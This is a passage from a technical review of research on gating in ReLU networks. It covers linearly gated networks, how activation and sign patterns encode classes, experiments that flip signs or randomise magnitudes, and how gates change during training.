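The same paper narrows the gap by restoring max pooling to the gate network, where average pooling had replaced it to keep the gates linear. This raises VGG-16's accuracy to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on CIFAR-100. But max pooling is nonlinear, so the gates no longer correspond to half-spaces. Even without gates, VGG-16 with max pooling as its only nonlinearity reached 88.3% on CIFAR-10, more than the linearly gated network without max pooling.

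In small networks the cost can disappear. Yadav and colleagues trained networks with five convolutional layers of 26 filters on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 96.3 | 72.2 |
| Linear gates, image as input to the values | 85.3 | 73.2 |
| Linear gates, constant input to the values | 84.9 | 72.2 |
| Deep linear network | 42.3 | 40.8 |

The ReLU network fits the training images much better, so the equal test scores may partly reflect overfitting. With ResNet-34 and ResNet-110, where both versions fit the training images perfectly, Yadav and colleagues found a gap of five to six points in test accuracy on both datasets. The small network is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a strong classifier loses with linear gates.

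### Where the half-spaces move

A linear gate is a boundary in the input space, so we can watch it move during training. Yadav and colleagues placed the inputs on a circle and chose a target function that varies slowly on the upper half and rapidly on the lower half. They trained a ReLU network and a linearly gated network, each with five hidden layers of 16 units, and a second linearly gated network with its random gates frozen.

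In both networks with trainable gates, far more paths became active for the upper half than for the lower. This pattern was visible after three epochs, when the loss had fallen from 0.5 to just 0.25, and it lasted until the end. Both networks learned the upper half within a few epochs but needed more than 100 for the lower half. The network with frozen gates took over 2,000 epochs to reach a loss of 0.01, compared with about 200 for the other two. After 8,000 epochs, its output still had spurious rapid wiggles on the upper half.

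The linearly gated network has extra paths because many of its half-spaces, especially in the last layer, had turned until they covered roughly the upper half of the circle. The numbers of open gates multiply across layers, so a modest shift has a large effect. Without biases, a linear gate is on for exactly one of any two opposite points. If 12 of the 16 gates in a layer are on at the top of the circle, only 4 are on at the bottom, and this layer alone triples the ratio of active paths at the top to active paths at the bottom.

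Yadav and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent gives more paths to the regions where the target is simple. They consider this a weakness, because the difficult regions need more paths. The geometry of the circle exaggerates the effect, because a linear gate without a bias that turns towards one half of the circle must turn away from the other. In the ReLU network, this constraint applies only to the first layer, yet the network showed the same pattern.

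They found the same imbalance on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, shoes and bags. They kept the labels of five classes, split the other five classes into 25 clusters, and gave each cluster one of five labels at random, which made those labels harder to learn. More paths were active for the images that kept their original labels. But the two groups contain different kinds of images, and swapping which classes keep their labels would show whether the labels cause the difference.

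Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, tested the more specific idea that training moves gate boundaries towards the places where the correct label changes. They drew points on a sphere in 100 dimensions and labelled them with a decision tree that had 15 splits, each a flat boundary perpendicular to all the others. They trained a linearly gated network with four layers of 20 gates on 30,000 points.

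Before training, no gate boundary was within 70° of any split of the tree. After training, every split had a gate boundary within 6° of it. The first split had the most gate boundaries nearby, with 13 of the 80 gates within about 17° of it. Each side of that split contains equally many positive and negative examples, so it helps only in combination with later splits, and the paths of a deep network can provide such combinations.

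A wider network did worse at finding the splits. With 100 gates per layer, 27 gates clustered around the first split, but four of the 15 splits had no gate within 17°. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent being greedy, which moves many gates to the same boundary.

They also used the gates to build a decision tree. After training a network, they clustered its gate boundaries, took the centre of the largest cluster as the first split, divided the data along it, and repeated the procedure with a new network on each side. On data labelled by a decision tree in 20 dimensions, the resulting tree classified 93% of the test points correctly, against 85% for the best standard tree-learning method they tried. The linearly gated network itself reached 96% and a ReLU network 91%. Decision-tree labels suit linear gates particularly well because the labels are constant on intersections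 of half-spaces.

On 20 real tabular datasets, the linearly gated network beat the ReLU network on 18, mostly by small margins. But the linearly gated network had more settings to tune, and the ReLU network sometimes did worse than a linear classifier, so better tuning might have closed some of the gaps.

### Do ReLU networks learn in the same way?

Yadav and colleagues hypothesize that their findings transfer to ReLU networks. Their best evidence comes from the circle, where both kinds of network gave more active paths to the same half at about the same time. They also cite similar accuracies on CIFAR-10, but similar accuracy doesn't imply similar gates, and the accuracies differ in larger networks.

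That difference is the main reason for doubt. Forcing the gates to be half-spaces lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 by eight or nine points, and the drop should be small if the gates of a trained ReLU network were already effectively half-spaces. ReLU gates have boundaries that bend wherever they cross those of earlier layers, and Banerjee and colleagues write that they don't know why bent boundaries might be better than straight ones. Results about half-spaces therefore leave out whatever the bends contribute.

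In the first layer, a ReLU network's gates are also half-spaces, so one could test directly whether their boundaries approach the splits by training a ReLU network on the decision-tree data. But the linearly gated network's boundaries moved least in the first layer. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the way its gate network multiplies matrices, since it didn't happen when every layer of gates had its own direct weights. So it isn't clear what their theory predicts for a ReLU network's first layer.

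*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) avoids the problem of transfer by starting from the ReLU network. It describes the network's learning with a gated deep linear network, in which gates switch linear modules on and off for different inputs. It recovers the gates from the trained ReLU network by clustering. The inputs that open a gate don't have to form a half-space, so the method can match the ReLU network more closely, but it doesn't give a simple formula for which inputs those are.

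## Reading and disturbing the gate pattern of a trained network

Retraining a network with frozen gates fits new values to the labels, so it doesn't show how the original network uses its gates. Other experiments keep the trained weights fixed. Some try to read an image's class from its activation pattern, while others change the signals during the forward pass and measure how much accuracy drops.

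### Similar gates for images of the same class

In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST and recorded which units of the last hidden layer were on for each test image. They plotted the images so that those with similar on/off patterns lay close together. The images formed ten clusters, one for each digit. The patterns from the same layer of an untrained network showed no visible structure. Some of the trained network's mistakes appeared in the plot, such as 4s in the cluster of 9s.

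A k-nearest neighbours classifier labelled each test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar gate patterns. It made 158 errors on 10,000 images, compared with 161 for the network itself.

They repeated the test on harder datasets. For the two CIFAR datasets they used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the pattern records which sum was largest. The table gives error rates in percent. For ImageNet, a prediction counts as an error if the correct label isn't among the top five guesses.

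| Dataset | Network's own error | Nearest neighbours on patterns |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, maxout | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-100, maxout | 34.5 | 43.6 |
| ImageNet, weaker network | 19.2 | 29.2 |
| ImageNet, stronger network | 13.5 | 20.4 |

Classifying from the gate patterns alone loses more accuracy on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-100 it loses nine points. Nearest neighbours on the full activations had an error of 37.5%, so about three of those points come from replacing the output layer with nearest neighbours, and the other six from discarding the magnitudes.

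### Activation patterns as hash codes

A hash code is a string of bits that represents an item and lets a program look the item up quickly. He, Lei and colleagues (*Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, 2021) proposed that a trained classifier's activation patterns already work as such codes. In almost every network they trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, nearly every training image had its own pattern, and images of the same class had similar patterns. For five convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier using the patterns labelled between 98.6% and 99.5% of the images correctly.

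An untrained network also gave almost every MNIST image its own gate pattern, as expected of random gates, but nearest-neighbour classification on those patterns performed poorly. Training makes the patterns of images in the same class more alike.

He et al. also compared the layers of a network with five hidden layers of 40 units each, trained on CIFAR-10. The first layer's patterns were almost all unique but contained little information about the class. In later layers, more images shared a pattern, and classification from the patterns improved. The last layer's pattern alone was about as useful for classification as the whole network's pattern.

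If nearly every image has its own full pattern, the images in a class can share only part of a pattern. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) therefore defines patterns that fix some gates as on, some as off, and leave the rest unspecified. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that such a partial pattern covers a union of activation regions. In the seven-region network, for example, requiring the third unit of each layer to be on covers the two regions 001, 001 and 101, 001, which together are exactly the inputs with $x_2 < 0$. Verification software can then try to prove that the network gives every input in the union the same label. Such a proof covers every input that follows the partial pattern, whereas a nearest-neighbour test checks only a sample.

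### The sign code

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, extended this work to networks without ReLUs. They write the output of each hidden unit as a sign times a magnitude,

$$h_j = S_j M_j, \qquad S_j \in \{-1, 1\}, \quad M_j = |h_j|,$$

and call the signs of all hidden units the sign code. For a ReLU network, a sign of 1 means that the gate is on and $-1$ that it is off. Smooth activation functions such as SiLU, GELU and tanh have no gates, but their outputs still have signs.

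They trained 540 models, covering three architectures (a fully connected network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer), four activation functions, three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), five training-set sizes and three random starts. For each model, they used only the signs of the last hidden layer to find the 15 training images nearest to each test image, and classified the test image from those. The accuracy was close to the model's own in every case.

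These were all large models for their tasks. In a separate comparison of sizes on CIFAR-10, the gap between the two accuracies was substantial for narrow or shallow networks and below three points for networks that were both wide and deep. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the gap was wider even for a network with eight layers of 1,024 units, which reached 82.6% while nearest neighbours on its signs reached about 78%.

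The vision transformer's signs come from the output of its last block, which doesn't pass through an activation function, so they aren't gates. The transformer result therefore shows that one can round the features to their signs, not that on/off units contain the class.

All of these models are also image classifiers, and a classifier only has to give the correct class the largest output. If the output layer has no biases, doubling every activation in the last hidden layer would not change which class the model picks. The same change would double a regression model's prediction, so magnitudes may matter more in regression. Göring and colleagues leave regression and language models to future work.

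### Informative and causal codes

A code is informative if we can work out the label from it. It is causal if changing the code, with everything else held fixed, changes the network's answer. Classifying codes by their nearest neighbours tests only whether they are informative.

We should expect the last hidden layer of a good classifier to be informative. The output layer applies only one affine map to it, so the earlier layers must already have made the classes easy to separate, and they use magnitudes to do so. In the eight-path network, the inputs $A$ and $B$ each open both first-layer gates. The gate of $b_2$ is on when $a_1$ is more than twice $a_2$, which is true at $A$, where $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, but not at $B$, where $a_1 = 5$ and $a_2 = 3$. The second-layer patterns of $A$ and $B$ therefore differ only because of first-layer magnitudes.

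Göring and colleagues tested one version of this objection. In neural collapse, which can occur late in training, the last-layer features of each class shrink towards a single point, so almost any summary of the features would reveal the class. *Emergence of Latent Binary Encoding in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* describes a binary code that arises this way in networks with an added linear layer and a special loss. But the fully connected networks that Göring and colleagues checked had not collapsed. In most of them, features varied more within classes than between them, and assigning each image to the nearest class average gave at most 60–70% accuracy, against about 80% for the networks themselves.

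That rules out collapse as the explanation, but not the more general objection. Nearest-neighbour classification only requires the few closest images to have the right label, and a last layer can achieve this long before each class shrinks to a point.

### Flipping signs and replacing magnitudes

Göring and colleagues tested whether signs are causal by disturbing trained networks in two ways. In both, they selected each hidden unit with probability $\alpha$.

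The sign test multiplies the output of each selected unit by $-1$ and lets the later layers compute with the result. At $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy fell to about chance for all four activation functions, both in fully connected networks on SVHN and in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The magnitude test has more steps:

1. Run the network normally on the image and store the sign of every hidden unit.
2. Run it again, and replace the magnitude of each selected unit with the absolute value of a random number from a standard normal distribution.
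3. At every layer, put the stored signs back, whatever signs the disturbed network would have produced.

At $\alpha = 1$, every magnitude is random. The ResNets still reached 93–95% accuracy with all four activation functions. The fully connected networks lost about 36 points with ReLU, 34 with GELU, 32 with SiLU and 2 with tanh.

In the sign test, flipping signs changes both signs and magnitudes in later layers, while in the magnitude test, random magnitudes can't change any signs because step 3 restores them. Göring and colleagues do this deliberately, since the random magnitudes would otherwise flip signs too. They argue that the sign test needs no such correction because negating a unit leaves its magnitude unchanged, but the negation also changes the next layer's inputs, and so its magnitudes. A sign test that matched the magnitude test would restore the original magnitudes at every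 layer after flipping signs.

The eight-path network illustrates step 3. At $A$, all four signs are positive. Suppose the random magnitudes in the first layer are 0.5 and 1.2. The pre-activation of $b_2$ would then be $0.5 - 2.4 = -1.9$, and its gate would close. Instead, the procedure restores its positive sign and draws new magnitudes for the second layer, say 0.8 and 0.3. The output is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, which does not depend on the random numbers in the first layer.

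Replacing every magnitude makes a fully connected network's output depend on the image only through the signs of the last hidden layer. The normal run computed those signs with all its magnitudes intact, so the result shows how well the output layer can work from them, but not that the network can compute them without magnitudes. Göring and colleagues say they did not test whether the network could recover the signs.

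They attribute the ResNets' robustness to skip connections. Global pooling before the output layer may also help by evening out much of the random variation.

For ReLU networks, neither test quite matches the idea of a gate. A closed ReLU unit outputs 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by $-1$, so the sign test never opens a closed gate. The sign test also makes an open unit pass on a negative number, which no ReLU can produce. At $A$, closing the gate of $a_2$ would change the output from 3 to 0, while negating $a_2$ changes it to $-3$.

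Negation thus disturbs the network more than a wrong gate does. A pre-activation without a bias is a sum of contributions from open units. Negating each contribution with probability 0.2 multiplies the sum by 0.6 on average and adds random scatter. To get the same ratio of average to scatter by closing gates at random, we would have to close 64% of them. We therefore can't infer from the drop to chance what 20% wrong gates would do to a ReLU network.

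The magnitude test has a similar problem. Under the paper's definition, a closed ReLU unit with a random magnitude outputs a negative number instead of 0, so the 36 points may overstate the loss from randomizing only the magnitudes of open units in a ReLU network.

### Letting the later layers compute their own gates

In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) had already run a test that restores no signs. They replaced each activation in one layer of a trained ReLU network with its gate (0 or 1) times a constant that kept the layer's signals at a suitable scale. The later layers, with their weights unchanged, then computed their own gates and activations from these inputs.

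On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to the original when they did this in the last convolutional layer but fell in the middle layers. The curve for MNIST was similar. VGG-16 on ImageNet also kept much of its accuracy when they replaced the last layer, but accuracy varied widely across the earlier layers. The later weights therefore depend on the magnitudes in the middle layers. Jung and colleagues treat the accuracies as lower bounds on the information in the gates, because the later layers had not adapted to the new inputs.

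Replacing each activation with the number of active paths from the input to that unit preserved more accuracy on MNIST than the gates alone did, but on CIFAR-10 it was no better, and in some layers of VGG-16 it was worse.

*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) reports a comparable test on the final features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Converting these features to bits after training, with the median as the threshold instead of zero, gave 90.0% accuracy. Training the network with an activation function close to a 0/1 step gave 96.1%.

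Real gate errors can be harmless. *Circa* (Ghodsi, Jha and colleagues, 2021) speeds up a cryptographic method that lets a server classify an image without seeing it. The slowest part is deciding whether each ReLU is on, so *Circa* uses a faster test that sometimes gets this wrong. One version of the test closes some gates whose pre-activation is slightly above zero, and another opens some whose pre-activation is slightly below. The closer the pre-activation is to zero, the more likely the error.

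ResNet-18 lost negligible accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced version of ImageNet when up to 10% of its gate decisions were wrong, even though nothing corrected the errors in later layers. In the sign tests of Göring and colleagues, however, flipping 10% of the signs reduced some networks to chance accuracy. The number of wrong signs doesn't reliably predict the damage because the magnitudes of the pre-activations determine which signs matter. A wrong gate adds or removes very little when its pre-activation is near zero.

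### Why wide layers might need only signs

Göring and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the last layer's magnitudes could become unimportant in wide networks. Let the last hidden layer have $d$ units, and let $\mu_j(s)$ be the average magnitude of unit $j$ over inputs where its sign is $s$. For a ReLU, this is the average activation when the gate is on, and 0 when it is off. The margin, or difference between the outputs for the predicted class and a competing class, splits exactly into two parts:

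$$\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{d} c_j S_j\,\mu_j(S_j) + b}_{\text{depends only on signs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{d} c_j S_j\,\big(M_j - \mu_j(S_j)\big)}_{\text{residual}},$$

where $c_j$ is the difference between the two classes' output weights for unit $j$, and $b$ is the difference between their biases.

If each unit favours the predicted class by a fixed amount on average, the sign part grows in proportion to $d$. The terms of the residual are deviations from an average, so they partly cancel. If they are roughly uncorrelated, their sum grows only like $\sqrt d$. Suppose each unit contributes 0.1 to the sign part and its deviation is typically 1. With 100 units, both parts are about 10. With 10,000 units, the sign part is 1,000 and the residual about 100. The ratio of the two parts, called $Z$, grows like $\sqrt d$. (The abstract attributes this growth to the sign part itself, but the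 theorem is about the ratio.)

A classifier that uses only the sign part can disagree with the network only if the residual is at least as large as the sign part for some competing class. For $C$ classes, this gives

$$\Pr(\text{disagreement}) \le (C-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z^{-2}\big],$$

where $Z$ is the smallest ratio over the competing classes, with the residual measured by its typical size among inputs with the same signs and prediction. With ten classes, a ratio of 10 for every input limits disagreement to 9%, while a ratio of 3 or less gives no useful limit.

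The bound needs only mild conditions, but its growth with width depends on the two assumptions about the units' average contribution and the correlation between their deviations. The average contribution depends on depth. In networks with one hidden layer, the units hardly favoured the right class on average, so the ratio stayed below 0.23 even with 4,096 units. The deviations were nearly uncorrelated up to a width of 256, but in wider networks their correlations could reach about 0.6.

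The measured ratios also grow more slowly than $\sqrt d$. For SiLU networks with six hidden layers on CIFAR-10, they were about 4, 5, 7 and 9 at widths of 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096. The ratio therefore a little more than doubled while $\sqrt d$ increased eightfold, so the average contribution per unit must shrink relative to the deviations as the network gets wider.

For tanh networks, the ratio stayed around 0.5, and Göring and colleagues report that it can also be small for ResNets. Yet these networks best withstood random magnitudes, so the theorem doesn't explain the most striking results of the magnitude test.

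### Penalising shared gates within a class

Göring and colleagues also changed the signs through training. They first took the five training images whose sign codes were nearest to a given image's and measured purity, the share of those five that belong to the image's class. Across fully connected networks of different sizes on SVHN, networks with higher purity tended to have higher test accuracy (rank correlation 0.83).

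They then trained networks with a penalty for similar sign codes among images of the same class. For ReLU, SiLU and GELU, they computed soft gates for all hidden layers, scaled each image's vector of gates to length 1, and penalised the squared dot product for every pair of images with the same label. If two images each have 100 open gates and 50 of these are open for both, the dot product is about 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.25.

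A SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 units still reached 97% accuracy on the training images but had a test accuracy of about 40%, compared with about 83% for a normally trained network of the same size. Purity fell to 0.34. ReLU and GELU networks behaved similarly. Tanh networks, for which the penalty used signs instead of gates, were partly resistant.

We would expect this if networks generalise through shared gates, because with little overlap between images, a network could learn each one without learning much about the others in its class.

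Göring and colleagues conclude that similar sign codes within a class are necessary for generalisation, although they acknowledge that the penalty may affect other properties too. In a ReLU network, the penalty also makes the full activations of a class less alike, because two images that share no open gate in a layer have orthogonal activation vectors there. The same drop in test accuracy would therefore be expected if generalisation depended on similar features, magnitudes included. To separate the two explanations, one could leave the gates alone and penalise similar magnitudes among the units that are active for both images.

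## How gates and values change during training

Trained gates are better than random ones, but it isn't obvious how gradient descent improves them. A 0/1 gate stays the same under almost every tiny change in the weights, so its derivative is zero wherever it is defined.

### How gates receive a learning signal

In a ReLU network, gates change as a side effect of updating values, because the two share their weights. Take again the unit with weights $(2,-1)$, which outputs 5 at the input $(3,1)$ and is off at $(1,4)$, where its pre-activation is $-2$. Suppose the correct output at $(3,1)$ is 10. A gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error changes the weights to

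$$(2,-1) + 0.1\cdot 5\cdot(3,1) = (3.5,\,-0.5).$$

The output at $(3,1)$ is now 10, as intended, but the pre-activation at $(1,4)$ has risen to 1.5, so the gate there has opened. The input $(1,4)$ did not affect this step, because an input with a closed gate contributes no gradient to the unit. Its gate opened because its dot product with $(3,1)$ is positive, so raising the unit's output at $(3,1)$ also raises the pre-activation at $(1,4)$.

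Lakshminarayanan and Singh divide training at the moments when a gate flips for some training input. Between flips, the path features are constant and only the path values change. When a gate flips, the neural path kernel jumps. With very small steps, the output stays continuous because the pre-activation is zero at that moment. In the example, the kernel's value for the two inputs goes from 0 to 7, their dot product.

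To analyse gate learning, they replace the hard gate with a soft one. The gradient of the output then has two terms:

$$\nabla f(x) = \underbrace{\sum_p v_p\,\nabla \phi_p(x)}_{\text{through the gates}} + \underbrace{\sum_p \phi_p(x)\,\nabla v_p}_{\text{through the values}} .$$

For a single unit with pre-activation $z$, gate $G(z) = \sigma(\beta z)$ and output $G(z)\,z$, the derivative with respect to $z$ is the sum of a gate term, $\beta G(1-G)\,z$, and a value term, $G$. With $\beta = 4$ and $z = 0.5$, the gate term is 0.21 and the value term is 0.88. As $\beta$ grows, the gate approaches a hard switch and the gate term disappears. The ReLU derivative is still correct without this term because the value is zero exactly where the gate switches.

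The missing term becomes a problem when the gate has its own weights $u$, separate from the value weights $w$. The output can then jump by $w\cdot x$ when the gate flips, and the gradient of a hard gate omits this jump. A soft gate gives $u$ the gradient $\beta G(1-G)\,(w\cdot x)\,x$, so if the output is too low and $w\cdot x$ is positive, gradient descent opens the gate further. Unlike a closed ReLU gate, a mostly closed soft gate still learns from its own input, but the gradient shrinks quickly as the gate closes. With $\beta = 4$, the gate's slope is only about 0.001 at a pre-activation of $-2$.

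### When the gates become useful

To find out when a network learns its useful gates, Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the CIFAR-10 network with global pooling for 60 epochs and saved its weights every ten. They then froze the gates from each of the six checkpoints and trained new values from random weights.

Gates from the first stage gave 72% test accuracy, compared with 67.1% for random gates. Accuracy rose at every later stage and reached 79.4% with gates from epoch 60, about the same as the ReLU network itself. So the first ten epochs produced only 40% of the total gain over random gates. The infinite-width kernel reached 77.4%, which was better than gates from early stages but worse than those from late stages.

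A second experiment measured how well the neural path kernel fits the labels. For $n$ inputs, let $\hat H$ be the kernel's matrix divided by the sum of its diagonal entries, and let $y$ list the labels, each $1$ or $-1$. The measure is

$$\nu = y^\top \hat H^{-1} y = \sum_i \frac{(q_i\cdot y)^2}{\rho_i},$$

where $\rho_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\hat H$ and $q_i$ its eigenvectors, each of length 1. It is small when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which are the patterns that kernel regression learns fastest. A similar expression with the tangent kernel appears in a bound on the test error of very wide networks.

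An example with two inputs shows how $\nu$ behaves. Let both diagonal entries of $\hat H$ be 0.5 and both off-diagonal entries be $c$. Then $\nu = 2/(0.5+c)$ if the inputs have the same label, and $\nu = 2/(0.5-c)$ if they have opposite labels. Raising $c$ from 0 to 0.4 lowers $\nu$ from 4 to 2.2 when the labels match and raises it from 4 to 20 when they differ. Similarity is therefore good within a class and bad between classes.

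Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 units to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, and found that $\nu$, computed on 100 images of each, fell during training. The dot products between the images are fixed, so the change must come from the overlaps. But $\nu$ can also fall without the kernel matching the labels more closely. Two images with nearly identical path features produce a tiny eigenvalue, and $\nu$ usually drops when their features move apart, even if the images have the same label. With 200 images, the lowest possible $\nu$ is 200, and $\nu$ is 40,000 when the path features are equally large and don't overlap, so only a value well below 40,000 would show that the kernel matches the labels.

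### Do gates settle before weights?

Pérez-Corral and colleagues use the term "regime change hypothesis" for the idea that gates stabilise early while weights keep changing. They tested it on 18 combinations of model and dataset. The models included fully connected networks, convolutional networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-34, and transformers for text and images. All used ReLUs, and in the transformers the researchers tracked only gates in the feed-forward layers.

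After every training batch, they measured the average absolute change per weight and the share of gates that had flipped on a fixed set of validation examples. They smoothed the two curves and rescaled each to run from about 0, its lowest level in that run, to about 1, its highest. The mean height of the weight curve divided by that of the gate curve is their measure of how much earlier the gates settle. A selection of results:

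| Model and dataset | Optimiser | Mean height, weights | Mean height, gates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | Adam | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| T5, SQuAD (text) | AdamW | 0.87 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | SGD | 0.80 | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | AdamW | 0.87 | 0.08 | 11 |
| GPT-2, WikiText (text) | AdamW | 0.97 | 0.08 | 12 |

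The ratio was above 1 in 17 of the 18 cases, with a mean of 3.85 and a median of 2.7. It compares the heights of two curves, not the times at which they level off. Pérez-Corral and colleagues caution against reading it as a time, although their abstract describes gate changes as decaying three times earlier than weight updates.

Gates can still be flipping when the gate curve is low, because the curve is rescaled. If the share of gates that flip per batch falls from 5% to a steady 1%, the rescaled curve falls from 1 to 0.

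The optimiser also affects the ratio. Adam and its variant AdamW divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so at a constant learning rate their steps shrink little even when the gradients do. GPT-2's weight curve stayed near its maximum for the whole run, which accounts for much of its ratio of 12. The ratio averages 4.9 over the twelve runs with Adam or AdamW and 1.8 over the six with SGD, but all the transformers used AdamW, so the comparison doesn't separate optimiser from architecture. These experiments deliberately kept the learning rate constant, whereas most practical training lowers it over time, which shrinks the weight updates.

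The experiment with frozen gates from successive stages also suggests that learning can continue when few gates flip, since gates still changed in useful ways well after epoch 10. A small share of flips per batch can add up over thousands of batches, and a few flips can affect the network more than many others do.

### Freezing settled gates to save training time

Mestre and colleagues, who overlap with the group behind the regime-change study, turned early settling into a training method called GLAI, short for GreenLightningAI. It replaces the small ReLU network, or head, that practitioners often train on top of a large pretrained network whose own weights stay fixed. The method has four steps:

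1. Train a head with half as many hidden units for a preset number of epochs.
2. Freeze its gates and list its paths.
3. Keep only the most important paths, and give each its own adjustable weight, which starts at the path's value.
4. Train these path weights.

In the eight-path network, GLAI would adjust all eight path values independently, although shared weights normally allow only six to vary independently. With the gates frozen, the output is linear in the path values, so training a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss is a convex problem.

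To choose which paths to keep, GLAI scores each one by multiplying the absolute value of its weight by the average absolute value of its path feature over the data. In the eight-path network, the path from $x_2$ through $a_1$ and $b_2$ has weight $-1$. Of the four inputs $A$ to $D$, it is active at $A$, where $x_2 = 1$, and at $C$, where $x_2 = 2$, so its score is $1\cdot(1+2)/4 = 0.75$. This score equals the average absolute change in the output when the path is removed.

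When several paths are removed, the sum of their scores is only an upper limit on the average change in the output. The path from $x_2$ through $a_1$ and $b_1$ has value 1 and score 1. Removing it along with the previous path changes the output by 0.25 on average, although their scores sum to 1.75, because their contributions cancel at $A$ and $C$. Selecting paths by score can therefore keep pairs whose combined effect is small.

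Mestre and colleagues keep as many paths as fit within the parameter count of the original head. For the Oxford Pets photographs, that head has 384 inputs, 256 hidden units and 37 outputs, or about 108,000 parameters. The half-width version has 54,000 parameters and 1.8 million paths, which leaves room for about 3% of the paths. The paper's worked example, for a larger head, gives 5.2%, but its figures don't match the paper's formulas, which give less than 1%.

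The table compares GLAI with the original head and with a linear head, which has no hidden layer. A speed-up of 2 means training takes half as long as with the original head. GLAI's training time includes the first stage.

| Pretrained network and task | Original head | GLAI | Linear head | Speed-up, GLAI | Speed-up, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, Oxford Pets (accuracy) | 88.1% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 2.54 | 1.32 |
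| RoBERTa, DBPedia (accuracy) | 97.7% | 97.9% | 95.4% | 3.50 | 2.68 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 (loss × 10⁴) | 1.63 | 1.70 | 3.00 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, WikiText (loss) | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.181 | 1.56 | 2.30 |
| MobileNet, Omniglot (accuracy) | 90.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 1.85 | 1.07 |
| XLNet, AG News (accuracy) | 52.5% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 0.92 | 1.39 |

Mestre and colleagues report an average speed-up of 1.92. The last two tasks give the model only a few labelled examples per class, and their results varied widely across the three random starts.

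It is unclear how much of the gain comes from freezing the gates. The original heads were trained with SGD and the path weights with Adam, and the paper doesn't test an original head trained with Adam. The linear head, which has no gates, beat the original head on three of the six tasks and came close to GLAI on two of them, so some of these tasks hardly need gates. The paper also doesn't test random gates, so we can't tell whether GLAI benefits from settled gates or would do as well with any varied set of gates.

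All six heads have a single hidden layer because the number of paths grows too fast with depth. With four hidden layers of 128 units, the parameter budget would leave room for about one path in 20,000.

### Gates that keep switching

In some networks the gates don't settle at all. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, studied a network with two hidden units and three adjustable numbers:

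$$f(x) = \max(0,\, wx+b) + \max(0,\, -wx+b) + g .$$

The network has to give a positive output at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and a negative one at $x = 0$. Every perfect classifier has $|w| > |b|$, so exactly one gate is on at each outer point. At the middle point, both pre-activations equal $b$, so both gates are on if $b$ is positive and off otherwise.

While $b$ is zero or negative, only the outer points affect it, and they push it up. Once $b$ is positive, the middle point pushes it down. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for a constant step size and provided that $|w|$ stays above $|b|$, $w$ grows without limit, $b$ converges to zero, and the middle point ends up with three fifths of the loss. This share implies that, late in training, step $t$ raises $b$ by about $2/t$ if it is zero or negative and lowers it by about $4/t$ if it is positive. The resulting cycle of two rises and one fall repeats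 forever, flipping both gates at the middle point on two of every three steps.

This reverses the order in the regime change hypothesis, since the weight updates shrink towards zero while the rate of gate flips stays constant. But the flips have almost no effect on the output. After 10,000 steps, $b$ never rises more than about 0.0002 above zero, so the two units together add at most 0.0004 at the middle point. The classifier's decision boundary converges to $|x| = \tfrac12$.

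Nguyen and colleagues found late switching on MNIST as well. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on 256 images of the digits 3 and 5, using 10,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent. In the last 150 steps, long after the network had classified every training image correctly, the activation patterns of the images they examined still changed at every step. Each image went through between 16 and 56 different patterns, most of which it had already had earlier in training. The researchers had picked the images that switched most often in an earlier part of training, so these were not typical. They also ran each version of the network only once.

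Gates can also change late and then stop for good. Wang and Ma (2023), in *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, analysed a network with one hidden layer, small initial weights and fixed output weights. The training data contain only two distinct inputs, $x_+$ and $x_-$, separated by a small angle, and $x_+$ appears more often. Early in training, many units shut off permanently. The others form two groups, one with positive and one with negative output weights, and their gates go through three stages:

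| Stage | Positive units at $x_+$ | Positive units at $x_-$ | Negative units at $x_+$ | Negative units at $x_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stalls, then reaches 100% | on | on | off | on |
| After the first change | on | off | off | on |
| After the second change | on | off | on | on |

Both changes come after the network has reached 100% training accuracy. In the second, the negative units open at $x_+$, where their output works against the correct label. As in the single-unit example, this is a side effect: training the negative units on $x_-$ also raises their pre-activation at the nearby input $x_+$. At first, training on $x_+$ lowers it again as soon as a gate begins to open. Once the network fits $x_+$ well, this correction becomes too weak to keep the gates closed. Wang and Ma prove that no gate flips after this change.

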